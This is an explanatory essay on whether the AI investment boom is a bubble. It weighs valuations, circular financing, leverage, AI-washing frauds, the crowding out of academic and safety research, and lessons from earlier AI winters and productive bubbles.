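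The Fed's November report describes guarantees of this kind from chip makers. According to Hong Kong Economic Journal's *聯儲局調查:87%受訪者列AI為突出金融穩定風險*, the Fed thinks large companies may be able to absorb the losses and so protect the rest of the financial system, but a downturn could hurt these companies far more than their balance sheets suggest. In the telecoms boom of the late 1990s, the equipment maker Lucent lent its customers billions of dollars to buy its products and lost much of it when they went bankrupt.

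Circular financing differs from the alleged billing between Builder.ai and VerSe because the chips exist and companies usually announce the deals. Its weakness is that many deals depend on the same few customers. In January 2026 Microsoft reported $625 billion of signed future business, about 45% of it from OpenAI, in which Microsoft owns a large stake. That is about $280 billion from a company whose 2025 revenue was about $13 billion. According to The Culled Criterion, the IMF links $650 billion of debt to $1.4 trillion of future cloud and chip revenue from circular deals.

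### Prices against profits

Economists usually start by comparing share prices with profits. In April 2026, when Lamont compared Nvidia with the tiny companies renaming themselves after AI, Nvidia was worth $4.8 trillion. It had annual revenue of $216 billion and annual profit of about $120 billion, so investors were paying 40 times profits. Cisco, which made equipment for the internet, traded at roughly 200 times profits at its peak in March 2000. By the close on 12 November, Nvidia had fallen to about 34 times the same profits, and the multiple was lower still on more recent profits.

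Cisco was a sound company, and its annual revenue has tripled since 2000. But its shares lost nearly 90% of their value and didn't regain their peak from that year until December 2025. Lamont thinks that Cisco was overpriced because investors were overvaluing everything connected with the internet, and that the wild behaviour of tiny internet shares was a clue. He doesn't know whether Nvidia is overpriced, but he sees today's renamed companies as slight evidence that it might be.

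The Fed's measures of the wider market are mixed. The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, is more expensive relative to profits than it usually has been. The extra return investors can expect for holding shares instead of safe bonds is close to the lowest on record. But analysts' profit forecasts have risen faster than prices over the past year, so shares have become cheaper relative to expected profits.

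That makes the forecasts crucial. Suppose a share costs $300 and analysts expect the company to earn $10 a share next year, so the price is 30 times expected profits. A year later the share costs $330 and the forecast is $15, so the price is only 22 times expected profits and the share looks cheaper. If the forecast then goes back to $10 and investors still pay 22 times, the price falls to $220, a third lower.

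An investment boom also raises reported profits for a while, because chip makers record their profit at once and buyers spread the cost over several years. If a hyperscaler buys $60 billion of chips that cost $18 billion to make, the chip maker immediately reports a profit of $42 billion. The hyperscaler spreads its cost over six years, so it reports only $10 billion in the first year. Their combined profits rise by $32 billion before anyone has paid to use the chips, which makes an index that contains both companies look cheaper relative to its earnings. When the buying stops, the chip maker's profit from these sales disappears, but the hyperscaler keeps recording the cost for years.

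Michael Burry, the investor known for betting against American mortgages before the 2008 crisis, argued in November 2025 that hyperscalers assume their chips will last too long. If the chips in this example lasted three years, the annual cost would be $20 billion instead of $10 billion. The companies reply that customers still rent old chips. Outsiders can partly check this claim against rental prices.

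Even after the November falls, the Bank of England judged that valuations were still too high on some measures and depended heavily on technology companies earning the AI profits that markets expect, according to Hong Kong Economic Journal's *英國央行:AI借貸激增加劇金融體系風險* (2026).

### Are companies rushing to sell shares?

In April 2026 Lamont doubted that there was a stock-market bubble because companies weren't issuing shares as he would expect in one. Managers, like the sellers in Akerlof's used-car market, know more than buyers, so they have reason to sell more shares when they think the price is too high. In 1999 about 476 companies listed in the United States, according to the economist Jay Ritter, and their shares rose by an average of 71% on the first day. In 2025 the companies in the S&P 500 spent about $1 trillion buying back their own shares.

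Anthropic's filing to go public on 26 October 2026 weakens this argument, since it is one of the leading AI developers and had been able to raise tens of billions of dollars privately. But a single filing, even a very large one, isn't a rush. AI developers also need a great deal of money for computing power, whether or not their shares are overpriced. Oracle, too, appeared to be raising money out of need rather than to take advantage of a high share price. It announced in February 2026 that it would raise $45 billion to $50 billion during the year, about half of it from shares and securities that convert into shares, even though its share price had halved since September.

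The test may also miss much of the recent share selling, because AI companies have been selling shares privately. OpenAI raised $122 billion in one private round, while all the American listings of 1999 together raised about $65 billion, or roughly $130 billion in today's money. Lamont's measure might have looked quite different by April if it had covered private sales.

Hyperscalers have mostly chosen to borrow rather than sell shares, which counts a little against a bubble. A manager who thought her company's shares were worth half their price would do better to sell shares than bonds. But interest reduces a company's tax bill, and the hyperscalers can borrow cheaply, so they might prefer bonds anyway.

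It would be more informative if established technology companies stopped buying back shares and started selling large amounts of them while prices are high. The period after AI developers go public will also matter, because insiders usually have to wait about six months before selling. The economists Eli Ofek and Matthew Richardson linked the fall in internet shares in 2000 to the end of many such waiting periods.

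### Retail buyers and borrowed money

Retail buying was a clear sign of a bubble in the dotcom boom. Americans put about $309 billion into share funds in 2000, the year the market peaked. Lamont sees milder signs now. He lists the success of retail investors, brokers' rising share prices (brokers earn more when the public trades a lot), and cases where the same thing sells at two prices. For example, a company that owns only $100 of bitcoin might trade at $200. He concludes that the market is "getting frothy, at least at its fringes".

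Borrowing is a stronger warning sign. In July 2026 the Bank of England said that borrowing in share markets had risen significantly, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *BoE publishes latest Financial Stability Report* (2026). The Fed found in November that hedge funds were borrowing more than at any time since its records began in 2013. A fund that invests $100 million of its own money and $300 million of borrowed money loses 40% of its own money when prices fall by 10%. It may then have to sell quickly, which pushes prices down further.

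Most other borrowing looks less worrying. American business debt is still high by historical standards, but it has been shrinking slowly relative to the economy, and household debt is moderate. Lenders charge companies unusually little for the risk of default. That suggests that either the borrowers are sound or lenders have become complacent, and one can't tell which until some borrowers get into trouble.

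### Who calls it a bubble, and who doesn't

Burry has bet against Nvidia, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in August 2025 that investors as a whole were overexcited about AI. Central bankers avoid the word "bubble" and talk about what would happen if expectations proved wrong. Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, sees a risk if markets overvalue the returns on AI, if profits arrive late or if the public loses trust, according to EconoTimes' *BoE's Bailey says AI investment poses risks to financial stability* (2026). He also credits AI investment with helping the British economy do better than expected. In a New York Fed survey, 20 of 23 market contacts named AI as one of the main threats to financial stability, up from 10 of 20 in the spring. Their concerns included cyberattacks as well as share prices, so the survey doesn't measure belief in a bubble.

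One argument against a bubble is that AI companies' revenue is growing quickly. Nvidia's grew from $130 billion to $216 billion in one year. Jerome Powell, then head of the Fed, pointed out in October 2025 that today's highly valued companies have real earnings, unlike many dotcom firms. Anthropic said that its revenue was running at more than $30 billion a year in April 2026, up from about $9 billion at the end of 2025. If growth has continued at that pace, the April figure is probably far out of date. After Huang's resignation, the fund manager Jed Ellerbroek of Argent Capital said that "the demand for the chips is not going down" and that buyers would switch if another company's chips became better.

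The products have also kept improving. The top score on the Remote Labor Index rose about sixfold in nine months, and the Bank of England says AI agents' capabilities have continued to grow. A company's early spending on computing power may therefore prove sensible even if it looks foolish for a year.

Nvidia's revenue is weaker evidence than it seems, because it is mostly other AI companies' spending. It is more useful to compare that spending with what the final customers pay. To recover one year's investment of $650 billion over eight years with a 10% annual return, the hyperscalers would need about $122 billion a year after running costs. A second year of investment at the same rate would double that. Some of the return will come from better advertising and other existing businesses, so the AI developers don't have to supply it all. But their revenue has to keep growing very fast for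 several years, and the forecasts already assume that it will.

Investors can therefore lose money even when growth is real. On 12 November, shares in Nebius, an AI cloud company, fell 17% after it reported sharply higher revenue.

### How much of it is hype or fraud

Fraud explains almost none of the total. Nate, Kubient, Joonko and AllHere raised about $106 million between them, and including everything Builder.ai raised brings the sum to about $556 million. At $305 billion a year, the hyperscalers borrow that much in about 16 hours. Even if undiscovered fraud were 20 times as large, it would equal less than 4% of a year's hyperscaler bonds. The gains of Farran's renamed companies, even at their peaks, were less than 0.2% of Nvidia's value in April.

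Hype is harder to measure, but exaggerated beliefs about today's products probably matter most in small listed companies and early-stage startups, where a buyer may know little beyond the AI label. The largest spenders can test AI systems as much as they like and see how many of their own customers pay for them. Li found that extra AI talk barely moved share prices at ordinary companies. Bond investors can lend to Microsoft without believing anything about AI agents, because its other businesses can repay the loan.

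Competition could still push well-informed companies into spending too much. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said in September 2025 that wasting a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate, but that moving too slowly was the greater risk. An investor who skips a $700,000 check to avoid losing a deal reasons the same way. If every large company reasons like this, together they may build more data centres than customers will pay for, even though each decision is defensible and nobody has lied.

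Hype probably adds to this by making it easier to raise money. AI developers raise money partly on their forecasts and use it to sign contracts for computing power, and hyperscalers cite those contracts to justify building more. An overoptimistic forecast could therefore support a lot of spending even if nobody lied about an existing product. Fraud seems likely to have a smaller effect on the boom than the boom has on fraud.

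### What a crash would cost ordinary savers

Many people who would never buy shares in Allbirds own shares in Nvidia through a pension or an index fund. An index fund holds every company in an index in proportion to its market value, so a company makes up more of the fund as its share price rises, whether or not anyone has judged the price sensible. In October 2025 the Bank of England put the five largest companies' share of the S&P 500 at close to 30%, the highest in 50 years. In the Fed's 2022 survey, 58% of American families owned shares directly or through funds and retirement accounts, and the median holding among them was $52,000.

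In the dotcom crash, the Nasdaq Composite fell by 78% between March 2000 and October 2002, while the S&P 500 fell by 49%. A similar fall from the Nasdaq's level on 12 November would take it back to where it was in early 2017. The table applies the dotcom falls to a family with $52,000.

| What happens | Loss |
|---|---|
| The money is in an S&P 500 fund. The five largest companies fall by 78% and nothing else moves | About $12,000 |
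| The money is in an S&P 500 fund, which falls by 49% | About $25,000 |
| The money is in a Nasdaq fund, which falls by 78% | About $41,000 |

The second row is probably the best guide to a bad crash, since other companies' share prices rarely hold steady when those of the largest companies collapse. The Fed warns that an unexpected drop in profits could lead to falling markets, tighter credit and less investment, which would slow the economy. Former IMF economist Gita Gopinath estimated in October 2025 that a crash on the dotcom scale would cost American households more than $20 trillion.

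A paper loss matters less to people who can wait. The S&P 500 has nearly doubled since the end of 2022, so a saver who was already invested then could lose half of her fund and be roughly where she started. A 30-year-old who keeps paying in would buy at lower prices. But an investor who put a lump sum into the Nasdaq at the 2000 peak waited 15 years for the index to return to that level, and a 64-year-old who needs the money to live on can't wait that long.

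Selling shares doesn't completely remove an investor's exposure to AI. Pension funds and insurers hold investment-grade bonds, and AI companies now issue a sizeable share of new ones. The Fed found that high-yield bond funds, life insurers and business development companies (funds that lend to smaller firms) hold riskier AI debt. Some of those funds have been limiting withdrawals. Government bonds don't expose investors to AI companies' debts, but their prices also fell in 2026 as interest rates rose, and the yield on ten-year American bonds reached 5.1% on the day Huang resigned.

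## Does the money come at the expense of research?

Critics of the AI boom say it also harms research, but they make at least three different arguments. Prosecutors argue that fraud diverts money from honest AI companies. Many academics argue that the boom pulls people and computing power out of universities and safety work. Others note that AI research has twice lost much of its funding after periods of great promises, and expect a crash to have the same effect again.

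### Money that honest companies didn't get

In the Justice Department's announcement of the Nate charges, acting US attorney Matthew Podolsky said that such deception "diverts capital from legitimate startups, makes investors skeptical of real breakthroughs" and slows the progress of AI. Christie and Manningham (2026), lawyers who sue on behalf of investors, report the same argument from justice officials in *The Rising Tide of AI-Washing Cases in Securities Fraud Litigation*. Neither they nor Podolsky estimates how much money is diverted.

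The share of AI investment that goes to fraudulent products is probably small. Nate raised about $42 million, which is about 0.02% of the $242 billion that AI startups raised worldwide in the first quarter of 2026, according to a Crunchbase figure quoted in Foley & Lardner's *Q1 2026* (2026). Stanford, Zheng and Gao's *Venture Monitor* (2026) uses separate data from the research firm PitchBook. In that data, AI accounted for 88.8% of the $267.2 billion in American deals that quarter, or about $237 billion, which gives the same percentage for Nate.

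That comparison is unfair to the prosecutors, though, because Nate raised its money in 2020 and 2021, when AI companies were raising far less. A better test compares several frauds with startup funding in the same years. Prosecutors have charged the founders of three startups besides Nate and AllHere that marketed themselves as AI companies. GameOn, a San Francisco chatbot company, raised over $60 million between 2018 and 2024, according to the Department of Justice's *U.S. v. Alexander Beckman et al, 25-CR-00012 RFL*. SKAEL raised over $40 million while allegedly misstating its revenue, according to the department's *Founder And Former CEO Of Artificial Intelligence Start-Up SKAEL Charged*. Joonko raised $27 million according to the department's *Founder And Former CEO Of Artificial Intelligence Company Charged With Securities Fraud*, though the SEC puts the figure at $21 million. Together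 the five raised about $180 million, all or nearly all of it between 2018 and 2024. American startups of every kind raised about $1.46 trillion in those seven years, by the sum of the yearly totals from Stanford and colleagues.

| Amount of fraud | Compared with | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The five startups, $180 million | All American venture funding, 2018 to 2024 | 0.012% |
| The five startups, $180 million | AI's part of it, if that was a quarter | 0.05% |
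| Twenty times as much, in case most fraud stays hidden | AI's part of it, if that was a quarter | 1% |

The quarter is a reasonable guess, since AI firms took 30% of the world's venture capital in 2022, according to the OECD's *AI firms capture 61 percent of global venture capital in 2025* (2026). Uncertainty about the totals matters more than the fraud does. For 2025, the OECD counted $258.7 billion going to AI firms, while *Global AI funding hits $211 billion in 2025* (Çelebi, 2026) reports that Crunchbase counted $211 billion. The gap is more than 250 times what the five startups raised in seven years, and probably comes mostly from different definitions of an AI company.

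Market values can make a fraud look much larger than the sum it diverted. Debevoise's *DOJ Signals AI Prosecution Priorities with Charges Against AI Technology Company Executives* (2026) confirms that Harish Chidambaran was indicted over iLearningEngines, along with its former finance chief, Farhan Naqvi. Prosecutors allege that the company made up at least 90% of the revenue it reported for 2023, according to Information Age's *AI firm allegedly fabricated virtually all customers, revenue*. The company was worth $1.5 billion on paper at its peak, but investors did not hand over $1.5 billion that could have gone to a rival.

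Not all of the $180 million would otherwise have gone to honest AI companies. A venture fund that turned Nate down might have backed a food-delivery service or another fake instead. Some of the money also went to ordinary business expenses. GameOn's founder and his wife allegedly spent over $4 million of investors' money on themselves, but much of the remaining $56 million or so presumably paid staff and suppliers.

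An honest founder in the same line of business may still have lost a lot, though this damage doesn't show up in totals. The median American startup raised $7.5 million in its first large funding round in 2020, so the money Nate raised would have paid for five or six such rounds. A rival shopping app that admitted to using a call centre would also have looked slow and expensive next to a company claiming 97% automation.

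Podolsky's other point, that fraud makes investors sceptical, would matter much more if it were true of the whole market, because honest companies would then find it harder to raise money because of other companies' lies, as in Akerlof's account of used cars. So far the evidence is against this. According to Crunchbase, AI funding rose from $65 billion in 2023 to $114 billion in 2024 and $211 billion in 2025, while the charges against Joonko, AllHere and Nate were making headlines. Stanford and colleagues found that AI companies raising money in early 2026 had last done so a median of 1.3 years earlier, compared with 1.8 years for other companies. Warier investors would probably have taken longer. The researchers attribute the enthusiasm largely to fear of missing out.

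### Startups outside AI

AI companies could also draw money from startups in other fields without anybody lying, as their share of venture capital suggests. International Business Times' *AI is Taking Almost Two Thirds of All Venture Funding* (2026) puts that share at 64% in the third quarter of 2026, and Business Today's *AI startups now make up nearly half of US venture capital market* (2026) quotes PitchBook's view that competition for AI deals leaves everybody else "fighting for capital".

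However, a share can fall while the amount stays the same. Startups raised $440 billion in 2025 (Riley, 2026, *Global venture funding hits record $510B in first half*). Subtracting the $211 billion that went to AI leaves about $57 billion a quarter for all other startups. In the first three quarters of 2026, the remainder was about $58 billion, at most $61 billion, and $57 billion. Crunchbase revises its figures, so small differences mean little, but funding for other startups doesn't seem to have fallen in absolute terms.

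These totals may even understate how well other startups did, because a software company that adds an AI feature and markets itself accordingly may be counted as an AI company. But without the boom, some of the AI money might have gone to medicine or energy. Smaller funds, which often back unfashionable companies, are also having trouble raising money. Five firms received 73.1% of the money that investors committed to American venture funds in the first quarter of 2026.

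### Researchers and computing power

Training a researcher takes five or six years, so when companies suddenly want twice as many, for a while they can only outbid each other for existing ones. Universities can't match the pay, so they lose researchers. The economist Austan Goolsbee described a similar effect of government spending in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* (1998). Much of the extra American public spending on research went into higher pay for existing scientists, which made research more expensive for companies.

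In 2011 new AI PhDs in North America went to companies and universities in about equal numbers, according to the AI Index, an annual report from Stanford University. By 2022, 71% went to companies and 20% to universities. In the summer of 2025 The New York Times reported that Meta had offered a 24-year-old researcher, Matt Deitke, about $250 million over four years. That same summer the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of American academic research, announced $100 million for a group of AI institutes at universities across the country.

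These figures don't show that research suffered, since someone who leaves a university for a company may do more research there, with better equipment. *Artificial Intelligence, Education, and Entrepreneurship* (2024), by Michael Gofman and Zhao Jin, comes closest to evidence of cause. It followed more than 200 AI professors who left North American universities for companies between 2004 and 2018. Students at the universities they left founded fewer AI startups and raised less money. The effect was clear when the professors who left had tenure, came from top universities or specialised in deep learning, the method behind today's models. But professors may also leave departments already in decline, and the study measures students' startups, which are only indirectly connected with research. The period it covers also ends four years before ChatGPT's release.

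Academics complain about computing power at least as much as about pay. For *$100K or 100 Days* (2024), Apoorv Khandelwal and colleagues surveyed 50 academic AI researchers at 35 institutions. About two-thirds rated their satisfaction with their computing resources three out of five or lower, and only a tenth had access to Nvidia's H100 chips, which companies were buying by the hundred thousand. Isambard-AI, the British public supercomputer that opened in Bristol in July 2025, has 5,448 advanced chips. By then, Elon Musk's company xAI already had about 200,000 at one site in Memphis.

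In the United States, a government task force estimated in 2023 that a national computing service for academic AI research would cost $2.6 billion over six years, or about $430 million a year. The four largest hyperscalers plan to spend that yearly amount about every six hours in 2026. Universities have fallen far behind, largely because companies have expanded their computing so much. A laboratory with the same eight chips as in 2021 can still run the same experiments, and its researchers can now download strong models that others paid to train. But it can't train a frontier model or independently check how a company trained one.

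Shortages can turn this relative loss into an absolute one. If data centres buy so many chips that a university must pay $60,000 for a server that used to cost $40,000, a grant of $240,000 buys four servers instead of six. Demand from data centres raised memory prices sharply from late 2025, so some laboratories have probably lost out. Nobody seems to have measured how much research the higher prices prevented.

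The Chinese finding that industries with more AI rhetoric went on to file fewer patents doesn't settle whether the money comes at the expense of research, because it can't show whether the rhetoric or the lower patenting came first.

### Public budgets

American public research suffered in 2025, but the AI boom doesn't appear to be the reason. The White House asked Congress to cut the NSF's budget for 2026 by 57%, from about $9 billion to $3.9 billion, and the agency cancelled more than 1,500 grants. The administration explained its cuts by objecting to research on climate, diversity and some social sciences, and it asked agencies to keep funding AI and quantum computing. Congress rejected most of the cut and in January 2026 gave the NSF about $8.75 billion, roughly 3% less than the year before.

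If the request had gone through, AI would have taken a much larger share of a much smaller budget. Chemists and biologists could fairly have said that AI was crowding them out, although the decision would still have been political. Private AI money may make public money look unnecessary to politicians, which would be an indirect form of crowding out. No published study seems to have tested this, and a test would be hard because private AI investment and public budgets change for many other reasons at the same time.

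### Safety research

AI safety research is a small field but has grown during the boom. Stephen McAleese estimated in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* that about 1,100 people worked on it full-time in 2025, up from roughly 400 in 2022. If each person cost $300,000 a year, the whole field would cost $330 million, or 0.16% of what AI startups raised in 2025. Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory had earlier found that about 2% of AI research articles between 2017 and 2022 were about safety. These estimates depend heavily on what counts as safety work.

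Many of those people work at the leading AI companies, so the boom pays their salaries. They also compete with product teams for resources. In July 2023 OpenAI announced a new team to find ways of controlling AI systems smarter than people, and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then, to be used over four years. Fortune reported in May 2024 that the team had never received anything close to this and that the company had repeatedly turned down its requests. OpenAI dissolved the team that month. Jan Leike, one of its leaders, resigned and wrote that the team had struggled to get computing power while products took priority.

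This is more direct evidence of crowding out than any of the national statistics, because the company chose between two uses for the same chips. But it covers only one team at one company, and neither the team nor the chips would have existed without the boom.

Governments pay for some safety research outside companies. The UK's AI Security Institute launched a fund of about £15 million for alignment research in July 2025. Philanthropists pay for much of the rest, and the largest, Dustin Moskovitz, made his fortune as a co-founder of Facebook. Independent safety research therefore depends partly on the price of technology shares, and a crash could shrink its budget just as companies cut their own safety teams.

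### The Lighthill report

AI researchers call the earlier collapses in funding "AI winters". In 1972 Britain's Science Research Council asked the mathematician James Lighthill to review the field. His 1973 report compared the field's results with its promises. Some respected scientists had written to him that machines might have general intelligence and human-scale knowledge in the 1980s, and might exceed human intelligence by 2000. Lighthill found that programs worked on small puzzles but failed on realistic problems because the number of possibilities grows too fast. A program that considers ten options at each step has 1,000 sequences to examine after three steps and ten billion after ten.

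The council then cut its support, and substantial AI research survived at only a few British universities, including Edinburgh and Sussex. The historian Jon Agar shows in *What Is Science For?* (2020) that the council had steered the supposedly independent review from the start, and that Lighthill believed throughout his career that good research stays close to practical problems. These findings complicate the usual account, in which a sober expert exposed the hype. Edinburgh's AI researchers were also quarrelling among themselves, which did not help. Lighthill's technical criticism was largely right, but a council that wanted to keep funding AI could have read the same evidence as a reason for more work.

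In the United States, it is easier to separate the funding cuts caused by disappointment from those caused by politics. Disappointment ended most funding for machine translation, on which about $20 million had been spent, after a committee of experts concluded in 1966 that it was slower, less accurate and more expensive than human translators. The Mansfield Amendment of 1969 was a political decision that affected basic research in many subjects, because it required the Defense Department to fund only research with a direct military purpose. AI laboratories that depended on open-ended military grants would have lost funding even if their programs had worked better.

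The British cuts lasted about a decade. In 1983 the government, alarmed by a large Japanese computing programme, launched the Alvey programme, which put £200 million of public money into computing research, including AI.

### Expert systems and Lisp machines

By then companies were also buying AI. The computer maker DEC used an expert system called XCON to check that customers' orders contained all the right parts, and estimated that it saved tens of millions of dollars a year. Other firms set up AI departments, hoping for similar savings. Many bought Lisp machines, expensive computers built to run Lisp, the programming language most AI researchers used. At a meeting of AI researchers in 1984, Marvin Minsky and Roger Schank warned that the excitement would end in an "AI winter", a collapse in interest and funding.

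The boom in expert systems and Lisp machines ended in about 1987, for two largely separate reasons. Ordinary workstations became able to run Lisp about as fast as Lisp machines at a much lower price, so Lisp-machine makers such as Symbolics lost their market. This could have happened without any disappointment in AI. Meanwhile, many customers found that expert systems gave foolish answers in cases their designers had not foreseen, and that the rules were expensive to maintain. Even XCON, which worked, had thousands of rules that DEC had to keep rewriting as its products changed.

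Public funding fell too. In 1983 DARPA, the American military research agency, began a programme called Strategic Computing, which promised a self-driving vehicle, an assistant for fighter pilots and a system to help commanders manage battles. It cost about $1 billion over a decade, according to the historians Alex Roland and Philip Shiman. Jack Schwartz, who took over DARPA's computing office in 1987, thought expert systems were clever programming with little future, and cut AI funding sharply.

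Disappointment explains more of this collapse than of the British one, since customers who had spent their own money also stopped buying. Changes of management and cheaper hardware explain much of the rest. Fraud plays almost no role in the standard histories of either winter. Companies and researchers mostly believed their forecasts, so a crackdown on AI washing wouldn't have prevented either winter.

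### What a crash might cut now

In 1973 a single British council could do great damage to the country's AI research because it paid for most of the work. Today the largest AI research budgets belong to companies. If investment fell, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta could keep doing research on a smaller scale with the profits from their other businesses. Developers that depend on new investors are more exposed. American venture investment fell by about four-fifths between 2000 and 2003, and another fall of that size would force some of these developers to stop training large models.

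Public research funding doesn't have to fall when share prices do. Congress doubled the budget of the National Institutes of Health, which funds medical research, between 1998 and 2003, a period that included the dotcom crash. But the government had a budget surplus in 2000 and now has a large deficit, so a crash that reduced tax revenue might lead to research cuts even if nobody blamed scientists for the bubble.

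### The case for productive bubbles

Some economists think bubbles often finance new technology. In *Technological Revolutions and Financial Capital* (2002), Carlota Perez describes a pattern that she finds in canals, railways, steel and electricity, cars, and computers. Investors rush in and build far more than current customers need, prices crash, and a longer period follows in which everybody else learns to use what the investors built. William Janeway, a venture capitalist and economist, adds in *Doing Capitalism in the Innovation Economy* (2012) that a bubble does more good than harm if it leaves something useful behind and doesn't bring down the banks. The American housing bubble of the 2000s met neither condition.

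The best-known example is optical fibre. Telecoms firms laid tens of millions of miles of it across the United States in the late 1990s, and most of it carried no traffic for years. Global Crossing, which had listed assets of about $22 billion, went bankrupt in 2002, and a new owner bought a controlling stake for $250 million. Because the original investors had already taken the losses, the new owners of such networks could charge low prices and still make a profit, which helped make video streaming and cloud computing cheap.

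Ramana Nanda and Matthew Rhodes-Kropf, in *Investment Cycles and Startup Innovation* (2013), compared American startups that received their first venture funding in hot markets with those that received it in quiet ones. Startups funded in hot markets were less likely to go public, but those that did were worth more on their first day of trading and had more patents, which other inventors cited more often. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf argue that plentiful money lets investors try more unusual ideas. Because the comparison of values and patents covers only startups that went public, it doesn't show whether the successes were worth the cost of the failures.

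AI infrastructure may hold its value less well than fibre, which can lie unused underground for ten years and still be useful. Suppose a company spends $10 billion on a data centre, $6 billion of it on chips, and goes bankrupt before finding customers. If the data centre sits idle for five years, its chips will be far behind newer ones, and a buyer might want only the building and the power connection, which account for $4 billion of the original cost. If customers arrive within a year, much more of the value survives.

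The boom has already paid for research that a cautious funder would probably not have funded. In September 2026 OpenAI proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force, solving a problem with a $1 million prize. Live Science reported that about 10,000 AI agents found the solution in 88 hours. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster disputes the credit for the method. In November he and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, released a proof that needs no outside force and was produced with a great deal of help from AI. The NSF's mathematics division has a budget of about $240 million a year, far too little to develop models of this kind.

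Investors paid for those models because they expected customers to pay for them later, and some of that expectation may turn out to be hype. A crash wouldn't undo the proofs, but it might slow later ones if the surviving companies decided that mathematics didn't bring in enough revenue to justify the computing time.
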